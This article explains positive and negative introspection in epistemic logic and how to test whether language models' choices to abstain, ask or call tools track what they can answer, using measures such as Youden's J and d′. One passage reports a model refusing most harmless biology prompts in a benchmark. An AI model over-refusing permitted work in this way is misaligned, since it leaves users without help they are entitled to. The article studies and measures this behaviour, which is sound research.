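# Testing whether language models know what they know and what they do not know, by their choices to abstain, ask or use tools

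## What do positive and negative introspection mean?

Positive and negative introspection are two of the best-known principles of epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies knowledge and belief. According to positive introspection, anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. According to negative introspection, anyone who does not know something knows that they do not know it. Philosophers have debated both principles since the 1960s, mostly with humans or ideally rational agents in mind. Researchers now ask whether language models know what they know and what they do not know. A model can answer a question, decline, ask the user what they meant, or look the matter up with a tool, and these choices may or may not match what it can answer correctly. Before any such choice can count as evidence, both principles and the word "know" need exact definitions.

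### Knowledge as truth in every accessible world

Modern epistemic logic began with Georg Henrik von Wright, who in 1951 treated "knows" much as logicians treat "necessarily", and with Jaakko Hintikka, whose book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave the approach its lasting form. In this logic, Kp means "the agent knows that p", where p is any statement. Because p can itself contain K, KKp means "the agent knows that they know that p", and K¬Kp, where ¬ means "not", means "the agent knows that they do not know that p".

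Hintikka explained K by way of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the idea with Zoe, who has sharp hearing but cannot see her yard. A hen in the yard would always cluck; a dog in the yard would never bark. Hen or no hen, dog or no dog: that makes four possible worlds. Suppose that there is in fact a hen and no dog. The clucking rules out both worlds without a hen, but nothing Zoe hears separates the world with a hen alone from the world with a hen and a dog. Logicians record this with an accessibility relation, R. World v is accessible from world w, written wRv, if an agent in w cannot rule out being in v. The definition of knowledge follows:

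Kp is true in w if and only if p is true in every world v such that wRv.

So Zoe knows that there is a hen, because both of the worlds open to her contain one, and she does not know whether there is a dog. She also knows that she knows the first and does not know the second. Her self-knowledge is perfect because the same two worlds are accessible from each of her two worlds, so what she knows is the same in both. Whether other agents have such self-knowledge depends on the structure of their accessibility relation R.

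### The axioms T, 4 and 5

Axiom T, Kp → p, means that if someone knows that p, then p is true. Hardly anyone disputes it. If a commuter feels certain that the 8:15 is running but the operator has cancelled it, she does not know that it is running, however good her reasons. T holds exactly when R is reflexive, meaning that every world is accessible from itself, so the agent never rules out the way things actually are.

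Axiom 4 is Kp → KKp, the principle of positive introspection, which philosophers also call the KK principle. Someone who knows her own telephone number usually knows that she knows it, and can tell you so before reciting it. The matching condition on R is transitivity, which means that if wRv and vRu, then wRu. Suppose that Kp is true in w, and take any v accessible from w and any u accessible from v. By transitivity, u is also accessible from w, so p is true in u. Since this holds for every u accessible from v, Kp is true in v, and since it holds for every v accessible from w, KKp is true in w. If u were not accessible from w, p could be false in u alone, and the agent would know p in w without knowing that she knew it.

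Axiom 5, the principle of negative introspection, is ¬Kp → K¬Kp. It says that if an agent does not know p, the agent knows that it does not know p. For example, most people asked for a stranger's telephone number can tell at once that they do not know it, without running through candidates. The axiom requires the accessibility relation R to be Euclidean, meaning that if wRv and wRu, then vRu. If the agent in w does not know p, then p is false in some world u accessible from w. Because R is Euclidean, u is also accessible from every world v that is accessible from w. The agent therefore does not know p in any of those worlds, so K¬Kp is true in w.

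### Deriving 4 from T and 5

Positive introspection (4) concerns what an agent knows, and negative introspection (5) concerns what it does not know. In standard epistemic logic, T and 5 together entail 4. Naumov and Pavlova (2025) give the full proof in *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*. Besides T and 5, the proof uses two background rules. Distributivity, K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq), means that an agent who knows an implication and its first half also knows its second half. Necessitation means that the agent knows every theorem of the logic.

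1. K¬Kp → ¬Kp. This is T, applied to the statement ¬Kp.
2. Kp → ¬K¬Kp. This is step 1 turned round (contraposition).
3. ¬K¬Kp → K¬K¬Kp. This is 5, applied to the statement ¬Kp.
4. Kp → K¬K¬Kp, from steps 2 and 3.
5. ¬K¬Kp → Kp. This is 5, applied to p and turned round.
6. K(¬K¬Kp → Kp), from step 5 by necessitation.
7. K¬K¬Kp → KKp, from step 6 by distributivity.
8. Kp → KKp, from steps 4 and 7.

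An agent who always notices her ignorance can find out that she knows p by noticing no ignorance of p. But she has to draw that conclusion, and in steps 6 and 7 we assume that she can. Necessitation and distributivity make the agent logically omniscient, meaning that she knows every theorem and everything that follows from what she knows. Hintikka saw this difficulty from the start, writing that a person may know p and fail to see that p entails q, particularly when the statements are complicated.

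Language models lack this closure in simple cases. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, questioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, about the platypus. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs, which cannot all be true. The proof of 4 from T and 5 does not apply to such a system. A model might flag every question it cannot answer and still be poor at recognising the ones it can, because nothing guarantees that it infers "knowledge" from "no sign of ignorance". Evidence for negative introspection is therefore not automatically evidence for positive introspection, and each principle needs its own test.

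### Objections to negative introspection

Hintikka accepted 4 and rejected 5. On his account, the alternatives to an agent's present state are states in which she knows at least as much as she does now. A state in which she has learned something more is an alternative to her present state, but the reverse is not true, because she knows less in her present state. R is therefore not symmetric. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, once T and 4 are in place, axiom 5 holds exactly when R is symmetric, so it fails on Hintikka's account.

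An everyday counterexample to 5 needs no theory of possible worlds. A traveller thinks she knows that her flight leaves at six, but it leaves at five. By T, she does not know that it leaves at six, because that is false. She also does not know that she lacks this knowledge, because she is sure she has it. So ¬Kp is true and K¬Kp is false, which contradicts 5.

The traveller believes that she knows p (BKp, where B means "believes that"), but she does not know it (¬Kp). If 5 held, she would know that she did not know p, and so would believe that she did not know it (B¬Kp), which contradicts her belief that she knows it. Anyone who keeps 5 must therefore deny that knowing something involves believing it, allow the traveller to hold contradictory beliefs, or accept that nobody ever wrongly believes that they know something. The last option is plainly untrue of people, and a language model that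 returns a confident wrong answer looks very much like the traveller.

Axiom 5 is false as a law about real knowers, but computer scientists and game theorists often still use it because they want to describe agents with a complete overview of their own information. Experiments can investigate how often a particular system satisfies it.

### Objections to positive introspection

Axiom 4 has had more defenders, including Hintikka. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his argument from a clarification he published in 1970. The argument relies on the idea of conclusive evidence, which is evidence so strong that no further inquiry could give the person who has it a reason to stop believing p. Suppose a person's evidence left open the possibility that she does not know p. Further inquiry might then reveal that she does not know it,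 which would be a reason to stop believing it, so her evidence would not be conclusive. If knowledge requires conclusive evidence, then whoever knows p is in a position to know that they know it. Hintikka granted that this concept of knowledge is much stronger than the everyday one, and he thought philosophers should be wary of it because it turns every claim to know into a way of closing the discussion.

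Axiom 4 is far less secure on weaker concepts of knowledge. Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman hold, roughly, that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process. A person can know p through such a process without having any idea that it is reliable, and so may have no way of knowing that she knows p. Similarly, young children and animals seem to know a good deal, but without a concept of knowledge they can hardly know that they know it.

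The most discussed attack on KK, from Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000), concerns knowledge from inexact observation. Someone judges the height of a distant tree by eye. The tree is 600 inches tall, and she cannot tell apart heights that differ by an inch. Her knowledge from looking must therefore leave a margin for error, so if she knows that the tree is not n inches tall, it is not n + 1 inches tall either. If it were n + 1 inches tall, it would look too much like a tree of n inches for her to know that it was not one. The contradiction with KK follows in these steps.

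1. She knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. By KK, she knows that she knows this.
3. She has reflected on her eyesight, so she knows the margin principle: if she knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall, it is not 1 inch tall.
4. By closure she puts steps 2 and 3 together, and so knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall.
5. The same reasoning takes her from 1 inch to 2, and after 600 rounds she knows that the tree is not 600 inches tall.
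6. By T, the tree is not 600 inches tall. But it is.

At least one of the assumptions must be false, and Williamson rejects KK. A thorough sceptic could instead reject step 1 and deny that she knows anything about the tree, but few people would accept that just to keep KK.

Defenders of KK have a reply that concedes less. *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle* (Cohen, 2023) argues that a margin principle applies only to what an agent knows from one inexact observation. This blocks step 5. She knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall from looking and then reasoning about her eyesight. The principle therefore doesn't apply to this knowledge, and the argument stops soon after it starts instead of reaching 600 inches. This is a good reply to this form of the argument, but it doesn't answer the reliabilist's objection to KK, which doesn't involve margins.

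Williamson's example is still a useful warning for anyone testing a model. Knowledge can be marginal, and failing to recognise marginal knowledge is much less surprising than failing to recognise secure knowledge. A model that does not recognise that it can name the capital of France has a worse defect than one that is unsure about a question it only just gets right.

### Knowing that p and knowing the answer

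The axioms concern statements, whereas most tests of language models consist of questions. Hintikka connected the two by explaining "knowing who" in terms of "knowing that". On his account, Bob knows who murdered Dave if there is some person who Bob knows murdered Dave, written ∃x K Murdered(x, Dave), where ∃x means "there is an x such that". With the symbols in the other order, K ∃x Murdered(x, Dave) means only that Bob knows that somebody murdered Dave, which he can know without having a suspect.

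A question-answering test requires the stronger kind of knowledge, because the model has to produce the answer. The model doesn't know the answer if there is no candidate that it knows to be correct, and negative introspection would mean knowing that it doesn't know. Yes-or-no questions are a weaker test, since random guessing would get about half of them right. When a question has several correct answers, the examiner has to decide how many the model must give. For "Who came to the party?", the examiner may accept one guest's name or require the full list, and that choice affects which questions the model is counted as knowing the answer to.

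### How language models produce answers

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking a token according to these next-token probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. After "The capital of France is", a competent model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris".

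The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, the log-probability, because products then become sums. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 have natural logarithms of about −0.11 and −0.69, so the pair has a log-probability of about −0.80. The closer the log-probability is to zero, the more probable the answer. Strictly, it measures how likely a particular string of words is as a continuation, although many researchers treat it as the model's confidence in the answer. Probability is therefore divided between "Paris" and "It is Paris", even though they are the same answer.

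A model's confidence, however it is obtained, is calibrated when it matches the rate of success, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration alone doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and gives 60% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated over that set.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token over a very large body of text. With only this training, the model may continue a question with more questions. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on requests paired with suitable replies, so that it responds to what the user wants. This training also shapes when the model declines to answer. Many models can also make tool calls, in which the model writes a short structured command that names a program, such as a search engine or a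 calculator, and gives its input. Other software runs the program and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there.

### What "know" can mean for a model

As a working definition, a model knows the answer to a question if it answers correctly and keeps doing so when the question is repeated or reworded. This is better than the common test of whether a model correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is ...". Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may supply Berlin there but Hamburg when the sentence is reworded. Under the working definition, T holds automatically because a wrong answer never counts as knowledge, and requiring reliability excludes most lucky guesses. The definition is close to reliabilism and therefore leaves positive introspection open, since answering reliably does not require the model to register that it can.

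Many philosophers would object that this is not knowledge. On one view that Fierro and colleagues examine, a belief exists only within a coherent system of beliefs. The platypus answers show no such system, so on this view Llama-3 does not know that platypuses are mammals, even though it gets the question right. They conclude that it does know by a more pragmatic definition, which requires only that a belief mostly lead to correct and relevant predictions. In their survey of 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists, 54% of philosophers said that language models do not currently know anything and 11% said that they do, compared with 31% and 34% of computer scientists.

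The objection is strong against inferring what a model believes from a high quiz score. It is much weaker against tests of introspection, which only require some fact about the model that its choices could track. Whether the model can reliably answer a given question is such a fact, whatever we call it.

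## How can the two principles be tested by choices?

To test whether a model's choices match what it can and cannot answer, researchers ask it the same questions twice. In the baseline run, the model must answer every question. Researchers class the questions it reliably gets right as known and the rest as unknown. In the choice run, the model may instead abstain, hand the question to someone else, ask for clarification or call a tool, depending on the experiment. A model that satisfies both principles and acts on its self-knowledge will answer the known questions and choose one of the alternatives for the unknown ones.

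In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same 1,000 factual questions twice. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The models first had to pick one of four options for each question, then answered the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. A model has no memory of an earlier run unless someone gives it the text, so its first answer cannot influence its later choice.

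Each item falls into one of four cells, where "declines" covers any use of the way out.

| | Model answers in the choice run | Model declines in the choice run |
|---|---|---|
| **Known item** | Fits positive introspection (4) | Counts against positive introspection (4) |
| **Unknown item** | Counts against negative introspection (5) | Fits negative introspection (5) |

Researchers need all four counts because a single cell means little by itself. For example, a model that answers everything will answer all its known items, which looks like perfect positive introspection but requires no self-knowledge. The right-hand column depends on the baseline run. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) explains that without a baseline run, researchers can tell how many of the answered questions were right, but not how many of the declined ones the model could have answered.

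### Opt-out tests with animals

The design comes from psychologists who wanted to study uncertainty in animals, which cannot say "I don't know". In 1995 J. D. Smith and colleagues reported on a dolphin that had learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip the trial and get an easy one. The dolphin seldom used the third paddle for very low tones and used it more as the tones approached 2,100 Hz, where it made most of its mistakes (Hampton, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, 2009).

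*Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (Hampton, 2001) tested memory instead of hearing. A monkey saw an image, waited, and then chose whether to take a memory test on it. A correct answer earned a favourite food, and declining guaranteed a less attractive one. On a third of the trials, the monkey had to take the test. The monkeys did better on the tests they chose than on those they had to take, so they were declining when their memory was poor. On some trials, Hampton showed them no image, and they overwhelmingly declined the test.

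In another kind of experiment, animals can get more information before they choose. Researchers hid food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in full view of the animal and sometimes not. Chimpanzees, orangutans and rhesus monkeys tended to choose a tube at once if they had seen the food go in, and to bend down and look through the tubes if they had not. *Dissociation of memory signals for metamemory in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (Brown, Basile and colleagues, 2019) used the same memory task in two experiments. In one, the monkeys could decline the test, and in the other they could look at the image again, which is the animal counterpart of a tool call.

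Hampton's review lists four requirements for such a test. The researcher must be able to score a main task, the subject must do better on some trials than on others, the subject must have a second behaviour available, such as declining, and the researcher must check whether that behaviour is correlated with performance on the main task. A strong model can easily fail the second requirement, because if it gets 99% of the questions right, hardly any unknown items remain on which to test negative introspection. The fourth can fail too, because a model that hardly ever declines provides little variation to correlate with performance. Kumaran and colleagues left Meta's Llama 3.1 70B out of their analyses because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

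Models are in some ways easier to test than monkeys. A monkey's memory of a particular image on a particular occasion exists only once, so Hampton could only compare average accuracy on chosen and forced trials. With a model, the researcher can repeat the same question and sort each item individually. Animals also have to learn the rewards by experience, and *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* notes that they typically need many hundreds of trials before they opt out strategically. A researcher can state the rewards to a model in the prompt. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, based a game directly on the animal tests. The model first takes a baseline test, and then may answer each question or delegate it to a teammate. Researchers who study animals dispute whether opting out requires any introspection or only a learned reaction to trials that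 look hard, and the same dispute applies to models.

### Rates, J and the phi coefficient

The four counts yield two rates. The positive rate is P(answer | known), the share of known items that the model answers. The negative rate is P(decline | unknown), the share of unknown items that it declines. Their sum minus 1 is Youden's J:

J = P(answer | known) + P(decline | unknown) − 1.

J is also the share of known items the model answers minus the share of unknown items it answers. It is 1 for perfect choices and 0 for choices unrelated to what the model knows.

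An invented model knows 600 out of 1,000 items. In run A, it answers 480 of the known items and 100 of the unknown ones. In run B, the prompt includes a warning that mistakes have serious consequences, and the model answers only 360 of the known items and 40 of the unknown ones. The table compares these runs with two models that always do the same thing.

| | Known items answered (of 600) | Unknown items answered (of 400) | Positive rate | Negative rate | J | Phi | d′ |
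|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 600 | 400 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | undefined | near 0 |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 | undefined | near 0 |
| Run A | 480 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.52 |
| Run B | 360 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.53 |

A model that always declines has a perfect negative rate, so it looks humble if we measure only how it handles unknown items, but its J is zero. Some real cases come close to this extreme, although the best documented one concerns dangerous requests rather than ignorance. *RefusalBench* (2026) measured how often models refuse prompts about biology. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of them, but its J was 0.038 because it refused 91.5% of the harmless prompts and 95.3% of the potentially dangerous ones.

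Other scores in the literature are J in a different form. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) averages a "prudence score", which is in effect the negative rate, with 1 minus an "over-conservativeness score", the share of known items that the model declines. The result is (J + 1)/2, so a model whose choices are worthless gets 0.5 instead of 0.

The phi coefficient, also called the Matthews coefficient, is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether the item is known and whether the model answers it. If a and b are the numbers of known items answered and declined, and c and d the numbers of unknown items answered and declined, then

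phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

In run A this gives 0.55. Unlike J, phi depends on the mix of known and unknown items. If the same model, with rates still at 0.80 and 0.75, took an easier test on which it knew 900 of 1,000 items, J would still be 0.55, but phi would fall to 0.38. The model would decline 255 items, 180 of which it knew. Phi is therefore useful for measuring how much a decision to decline reveals in a particular set of questions, but misleading for comparing models that know different amounts.

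The percentage of items on which the choice was right is the most obvious measure and the worst of the group. The model that always answers gets 60% in the invented case and would get 90% on the easier test. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example. The researchers asked three commercial models trivia questions and, in separate sessions, whether they knew the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest raw agreement between whether it claimed to know an answer and whether it got the question right, 90.7%. But it got 93% of the questions right and answered yes 96% of the time. The published percentages imply that it answered yes for 97% of the items it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, which gives a J of 0.09.

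### Separating discrimination from caution with d′

J fell from 0.55 to 0.50 between runs A and B, but the measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") suggests that this was not a loss of self-knowledge. d′ comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say yes.

Suppose that every question produces some degree of confidence in the model. Known items produce more on average than unknown ones, but the two groups overlap, and in each group confidence follows a bell curve of the same width. The model answers whenever its confidence is above a threshold. Then d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

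d′ = z(P(answer | known)) − z(P(answer | unknown)).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In run A, d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.25) = 0.84 + 0.67, or about 1.5. In run B it is z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28, also about 1.5, so the curves are as far apart as before. The threshold, calculated as minus half the sum of the two z values, has moved from −0.08 to 0.51, about 0.6 standard deviations towards caution. The warning made the model more reluctant to answer but did not change how well it told its known items from its unknown ones. J fell because, for a given d′, it is highest when the threshold lies halfway between the two curves, and run A was already close to that point.

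The same thing happens with real models. Park and colleagues report almost identical values of d′ for OpenAI's GPT 5.2 (0.94) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), but J, calculated from their percentages, is 0.18 for GPT 5.2 and 0.32 for Claude. GPT 5.2 said that it knew the answer to 93% of the questions, and Claude said so for 82%. Ranking the two by J would make Claude's self-knowledge look much better, although the models differ mostly in caution.

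When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which applies the same formulas to refusals of unsafe requests, handles this with the log-linear correction, which adds half an item to each count and one item to each total. A more serious problem is that the formulas assume the two bell curves have the same width. If confidence varies more among known items than among unknown ones, d′ will change even when only the threshold has moved. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) therefore fits a model that allows the widths to differ. A researcher without enough data for that can repeat the choice run with milder and sterner instructions and check whether d′ stays the same.

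Two models can also differ in d′ without differing in self-knowledge. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, point out that the evidence a model has for its answer limits the evidence it has for judging that answer, so a model that is better at the task tends to look better at knowing when it is right. To correct for this, they use a measure from psychology called meta-d′, which is the d′ that an ideal observer would need on the task itself to produce the model's confidence ratings, and divide it by the model's actual d′ on the task. A ratio of 1 means that the model's confidence uses all the evidence behind its answers. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all had ratios between 0.5 and 1 on three two-way tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative in tone. This efficiency seems to matter in practice.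 In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), models with higher efficiency on a related measure gained more accuracy from answering only half of the questions, with a rank correlation of 0.80. However, meta-d′ requires tasks with two possible answers, which rules out most of the factual questions in this field.

### Where the threshold should lie

How cautious a model ought to be depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering earns on average

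p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c.

This is greater than 0, the reward for abstaining, exactly when

p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With c = 3 the threshold is 0.75, and with c = 9 it is 0.90. With c = 0, as in an ordinary exam that only counts right answers, the threshold is 0, and even a guess that is very unlikely to be right is worth making. A model that answers unknown items under this rule may be aware that it is guessing, so its answers are not evidence against negative introspection.

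The animal tests follow the same formula. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five images in a row and then asked which of two had come earlier. A right answer earned two pellets, a wrong one earned none, and declining earned one. Compared with declining, a right answer gained the monkey one pellet and a wrong one lost it one, so c is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A monkey with no idea would be right half the time, so guessing and declining would earn it the same number of pellets on average. Mistakes also brought a pause with a blank screen, which made declining the better choice for such a monkey.

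Like the best threshold, any score in points depends on c. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists a measure called "effective reliability", which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions. This amounts to setting c = 1. If the invented model gets its known items right and its unknown items wrong, run A then scores 480 − 100 = 380 points and run B scores 360 − 40 = 320. At c = 3, run B leads by 240 points to 180, and at c = 2 the runs tie. Neither run is better in itself, so anyone who publishes only one such score for a benchmark has chosen how heavily to penalise mistakes without saying so.

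The penalty should also match the researcher's cutoff for counting an item as known. Suppose an item counts as known if the model gets it right at least 75% of the time, but the prompt sets the penalty c at 9. A model that gets an item right 80% of the time should decline it, because 0.80 is below the answering threshold of 0.90. The four-cell table would count this sensible decision as a failure of positive introspection. Setting c = 3 avoids the problem because it lowers the answering threshold to 0.75, the same as the cutoff for knowing.

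Many experiments leave the penalty vague. In their choice run, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to be very careful and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", but gave no numbers. They then estimated the threshold from the results, as the baseline confidence at which a model was equally likely to answer and to abstain. This is reasonable, but two models may abstain at different rates only because they interpret the warning differently. Models do respond to such hints. When Servajean and Servajean added to the prompt that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk, all three of their models became less likely to give that answer.

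The formula uses the true probability p, but the model can only act on its own estimate of p. An overconfident model may perfectly rank items by how likely it is to answer them correctly and still answer far too many. This calibration error will appear as a threshold that is too low for the stated penalty, even though d′ may be excellent.

### The price of help

Delegating and calling a tool differ from abstaining because they can still produce a right answer. Suppose help gives the right answer with probability q and costs h points. Its average value is q(1 + c) − c − h. Comparing this with the value of answering alone, the model should take the help whenever

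p < q − h/(1 + c).

With c = 1, q = 0.95 and h = 0.2, the model should choose help whenever p is below 0.85. So a model that gets an item right four times out of five should still look it up, although most people would say that it knows the answer. If h = 0, the threshold rises to 0.95, and the model should look up almost everything. Its choice to use help is then very weak evidence that it does not know the answer; a person may likewise check a telephone number they know quite well before dialling.

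A larger deduction for help makes the choice more informative, up to a limit. In this example, a deduction of 0.9 lowers the threshold for help to 0.5, the same as the threshold for abstaining. Above that, help is worth less than abstaining, so the model should never use it. For any values of c and q, if help is worth using, its threshold is higher than the threshold for abstaining. A tool call is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than an abstention under the same penalty for wrong answers. Offering both options in the same run is a mistake, because a model that weighs them correctly will only ever use one.

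The model also needs some idea of how good the help is, so Ackerman showed each model how its teammate had done on an earlier set of questions. It is harder to make the penalty for not answering real. A monkey that declines a test gives up food it could have had, while a language model in an experiment only reads that it will lose points. If the model ignores the penalty, it may be failing to follow the instruction or do the arithmetic, and neither has much to do with introspection.

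### Which response fits which gap

A model can be unable to answer for different reasons, and each way out suits a different one.

Abstention can reveal missing knowledge when the question is complete and has a settled answer. For example, "Who received the Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" has a known answer and needs no clarification. If a model abstains on this question but answers similar ones whose answers it knows, its choices vary with what it knows.

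Clarifying questions reveal missing input. If someone asks when the next train leaves without naming a station, even a model that knows every timetable cannot answer. To test this, a researcher can take a question that the model answers correctly and delete one necessary detail. The complete version is the baseline, and the deletion guarantees that the shortened version has no determinate answer, much as Hampton guaranteed ignorance by showing his monkeys no image. But answerability is a property of the question. Anyone can see that the train question lacks a station without knowing anything about the model, so asking a good clarifying question may require careful reading more than self-knowledge.

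Tool calls show where a model lacks facts or computing power. A search engine supplies yesterday's exchange rate, which no model could have learned in training, and a calculator supplies the product of two nine-digit numbers. The baseline run must exclude the tool, since otherwise it measures what the model and the tool can do together. In arithmetic, a model may know how to multiply and still lose track of the digits, so it has to recognise the limit of a skill rather than a missing fact.

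An experiment that mixes these gaps but offers one response for all of them is hard to interpret. In their choice run, Kumaran and colleagues warned the models that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. A model that abstained could have meant "I don't know which of these is right" or "none of these is right", and the second is a mistaken belief about the question. Wen and colleagues divide abstentions into those that concern the query, the model's knowledge and human values. The last group includes refusals of dangerous requests. Questions that might provoke such refusals do not belong in a test of introspection, because a model can refuse to explain something it knows well.

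### Errors in sorting the items

The whole test depends on the baseline run, and a baseline run can go wrong. The simplest error is the lucky guess. If a model knows a share k of the items and guesses blindly among m options on the rest, the share it gets right is k + (1 − k)/m. Solving for k gives the standard correction for guessing:

k = (share right − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

On a four-option test with 70% right answers, k is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. The invented model from before would get this score, since it knows 600 items and guesses 100 of the other 400 correctly. A researcher with a single baseline run would count 700 known items, but one in seven of them would be a lucky guess. In run A the model would answer only a quarter of those lucky guesses, so its positive rate would appear to be 505/700, or 0.72, instead of 0.80, and J would appear to be 0.47 instead of 0.55. Lucky guesses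 thus make the model look worse at positive introspection than it is. In general, if a share λ of the apparently known items are lucky guesses and the model treats them like its other unknown items, the measured J is the true J multiplied by 1 − λ.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions on which models had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. On average the models were right about 66% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The correction for guessing puts the share of answers they knew at (0.66 − 0.50)/0.50, or about a third, rather than two thirds. This estimate assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A model that leaned slightly towards the right answer on every question would also score 66%, but might not know any of the answers reliably.

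Repeating each question guards against lucky guesses better than a formula does, because the formula corrects only the total and doesn't identify which answers were lucky. Yang and colleagues sample several answers to each question and count it as known if the share of correct ones reaches a set level. If that level is eight out of ten, a blind guesser with four options would reach it on fewer than one in a thousand items, while a model that is right 90% of the time would reach it on 93% of them. Requiring ten out of ten would exclude about two thirds of the second model's items. These figures assume that the guesses are independent. A model that always picks the first option when it doesn't know the answer will be right every time if the correct option stays first, so the order of the options has to change between repetitions. Kumaran and colleagues shuffled the options when they ran GPT-4o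 twenty times on each question to measure how hard the question was.

Rewording the question is a further check, because a model may answer correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. The choice run is itself a kind of rewording, since it has a longer prompt and an extra option, and Ackerman found that a change of context alone can alter a model's answers. A model may therefore answer a known item in the choice run and get it wrong. The four-cell table still counts this as "known and answered", because it records the choice, but a researcher should report how often it happens. If it is common, the baseline run does not reliably show what the model knows in the choice run.

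Strict sorting leaves some items in the middle, which the model gets right perhaps half the time. Williamson's argument about inexact knowledge gives reason to expect positive introspection to fail on these items, so leaving them out makes the test much easier. Many researchers would like to drop them, which makes the results look cleaner, but it is fairer to report J both with and without them. A model may also decline an item in the baseline run despite being told to answer. Ackerman excluded such questions from the analysis. This is understandable, since there is no answer to mark, but it may remove the items on which the model's ignorance was plainest.

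Testers also have to recognise abstentions, which is trivial if the model picks a numbered option. If it writes freely, someone has to decide whether "I'm not certain, but it may have been Berlin" is an answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) used another language model to decide this, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. If the other 12% are errors, and they are equally frequent for answers and abstentions and for known and unknown items, they multiply any J by 1 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.76. The invented model's J of 0.55 would then be measured as 0.42.

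### What a choice leaves open about second-order knowledge

If a researcher avoids all these errors and finds a high J, the model's choices carry information about what it can answer. Whether this amounts to KKp and K¬Kp depends on what K is taken to require. The possible-worlds definition doesn't require the agent to have a concept of knowledge. A model with an internal state that perfectly separated its known items from its unknown ones would have the information that both axioms require. Someone who thinks second-order knowledge requires the concept will not accept this as an example. The experiment can establish whether the model has the information, but it cannot settle that disagreement.

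It also does not show where the information comes from. The model might decline simply because the question contains a rare name, a surface cue that an outsider could also read.

The cell that fits negative introspection also has a logical gap. A cautious model might follow the rule "answer only if you know that you know", and so decline whenever KKp is false. But KKp can be false even if the model does not know that it is ignorant (K¬Kp), because it may have no idea whether it knows the answer. Either state is a good reason not to answer, so ordinary abstention does not distinguish between them.

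A third choice would separate them. Besides answering or abstaining, the model could bet that its own answer would be wrong, winning 1 point if its answer in the baseline run was wrong and losing c if it was right. The bet gains points on average only when p is below 1/(1 + c). With c = 3, the model should answer when p is above 0.75, bet on its own failure when p is below 0.25, and abstain in between. The questions should be open-ended, since a blind guess among four options would be right a quarter of the time. A model that reliably bet against itself on its unknown items would come much closer to satisfying axiom 5 than one that only declined to answer them.

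## Do models pass on the questions they would get wrong?

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the probabilities that T5, BART and GPT-2 gave to their answers matched how often those answers were right. Its answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at Anthropic to predict, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". Larger models made better predictions. To create the training data, the model wrote 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the data contained the question 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". The researchers then trained the whole model on these labels, together with a small extra output that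 produced the prediction.

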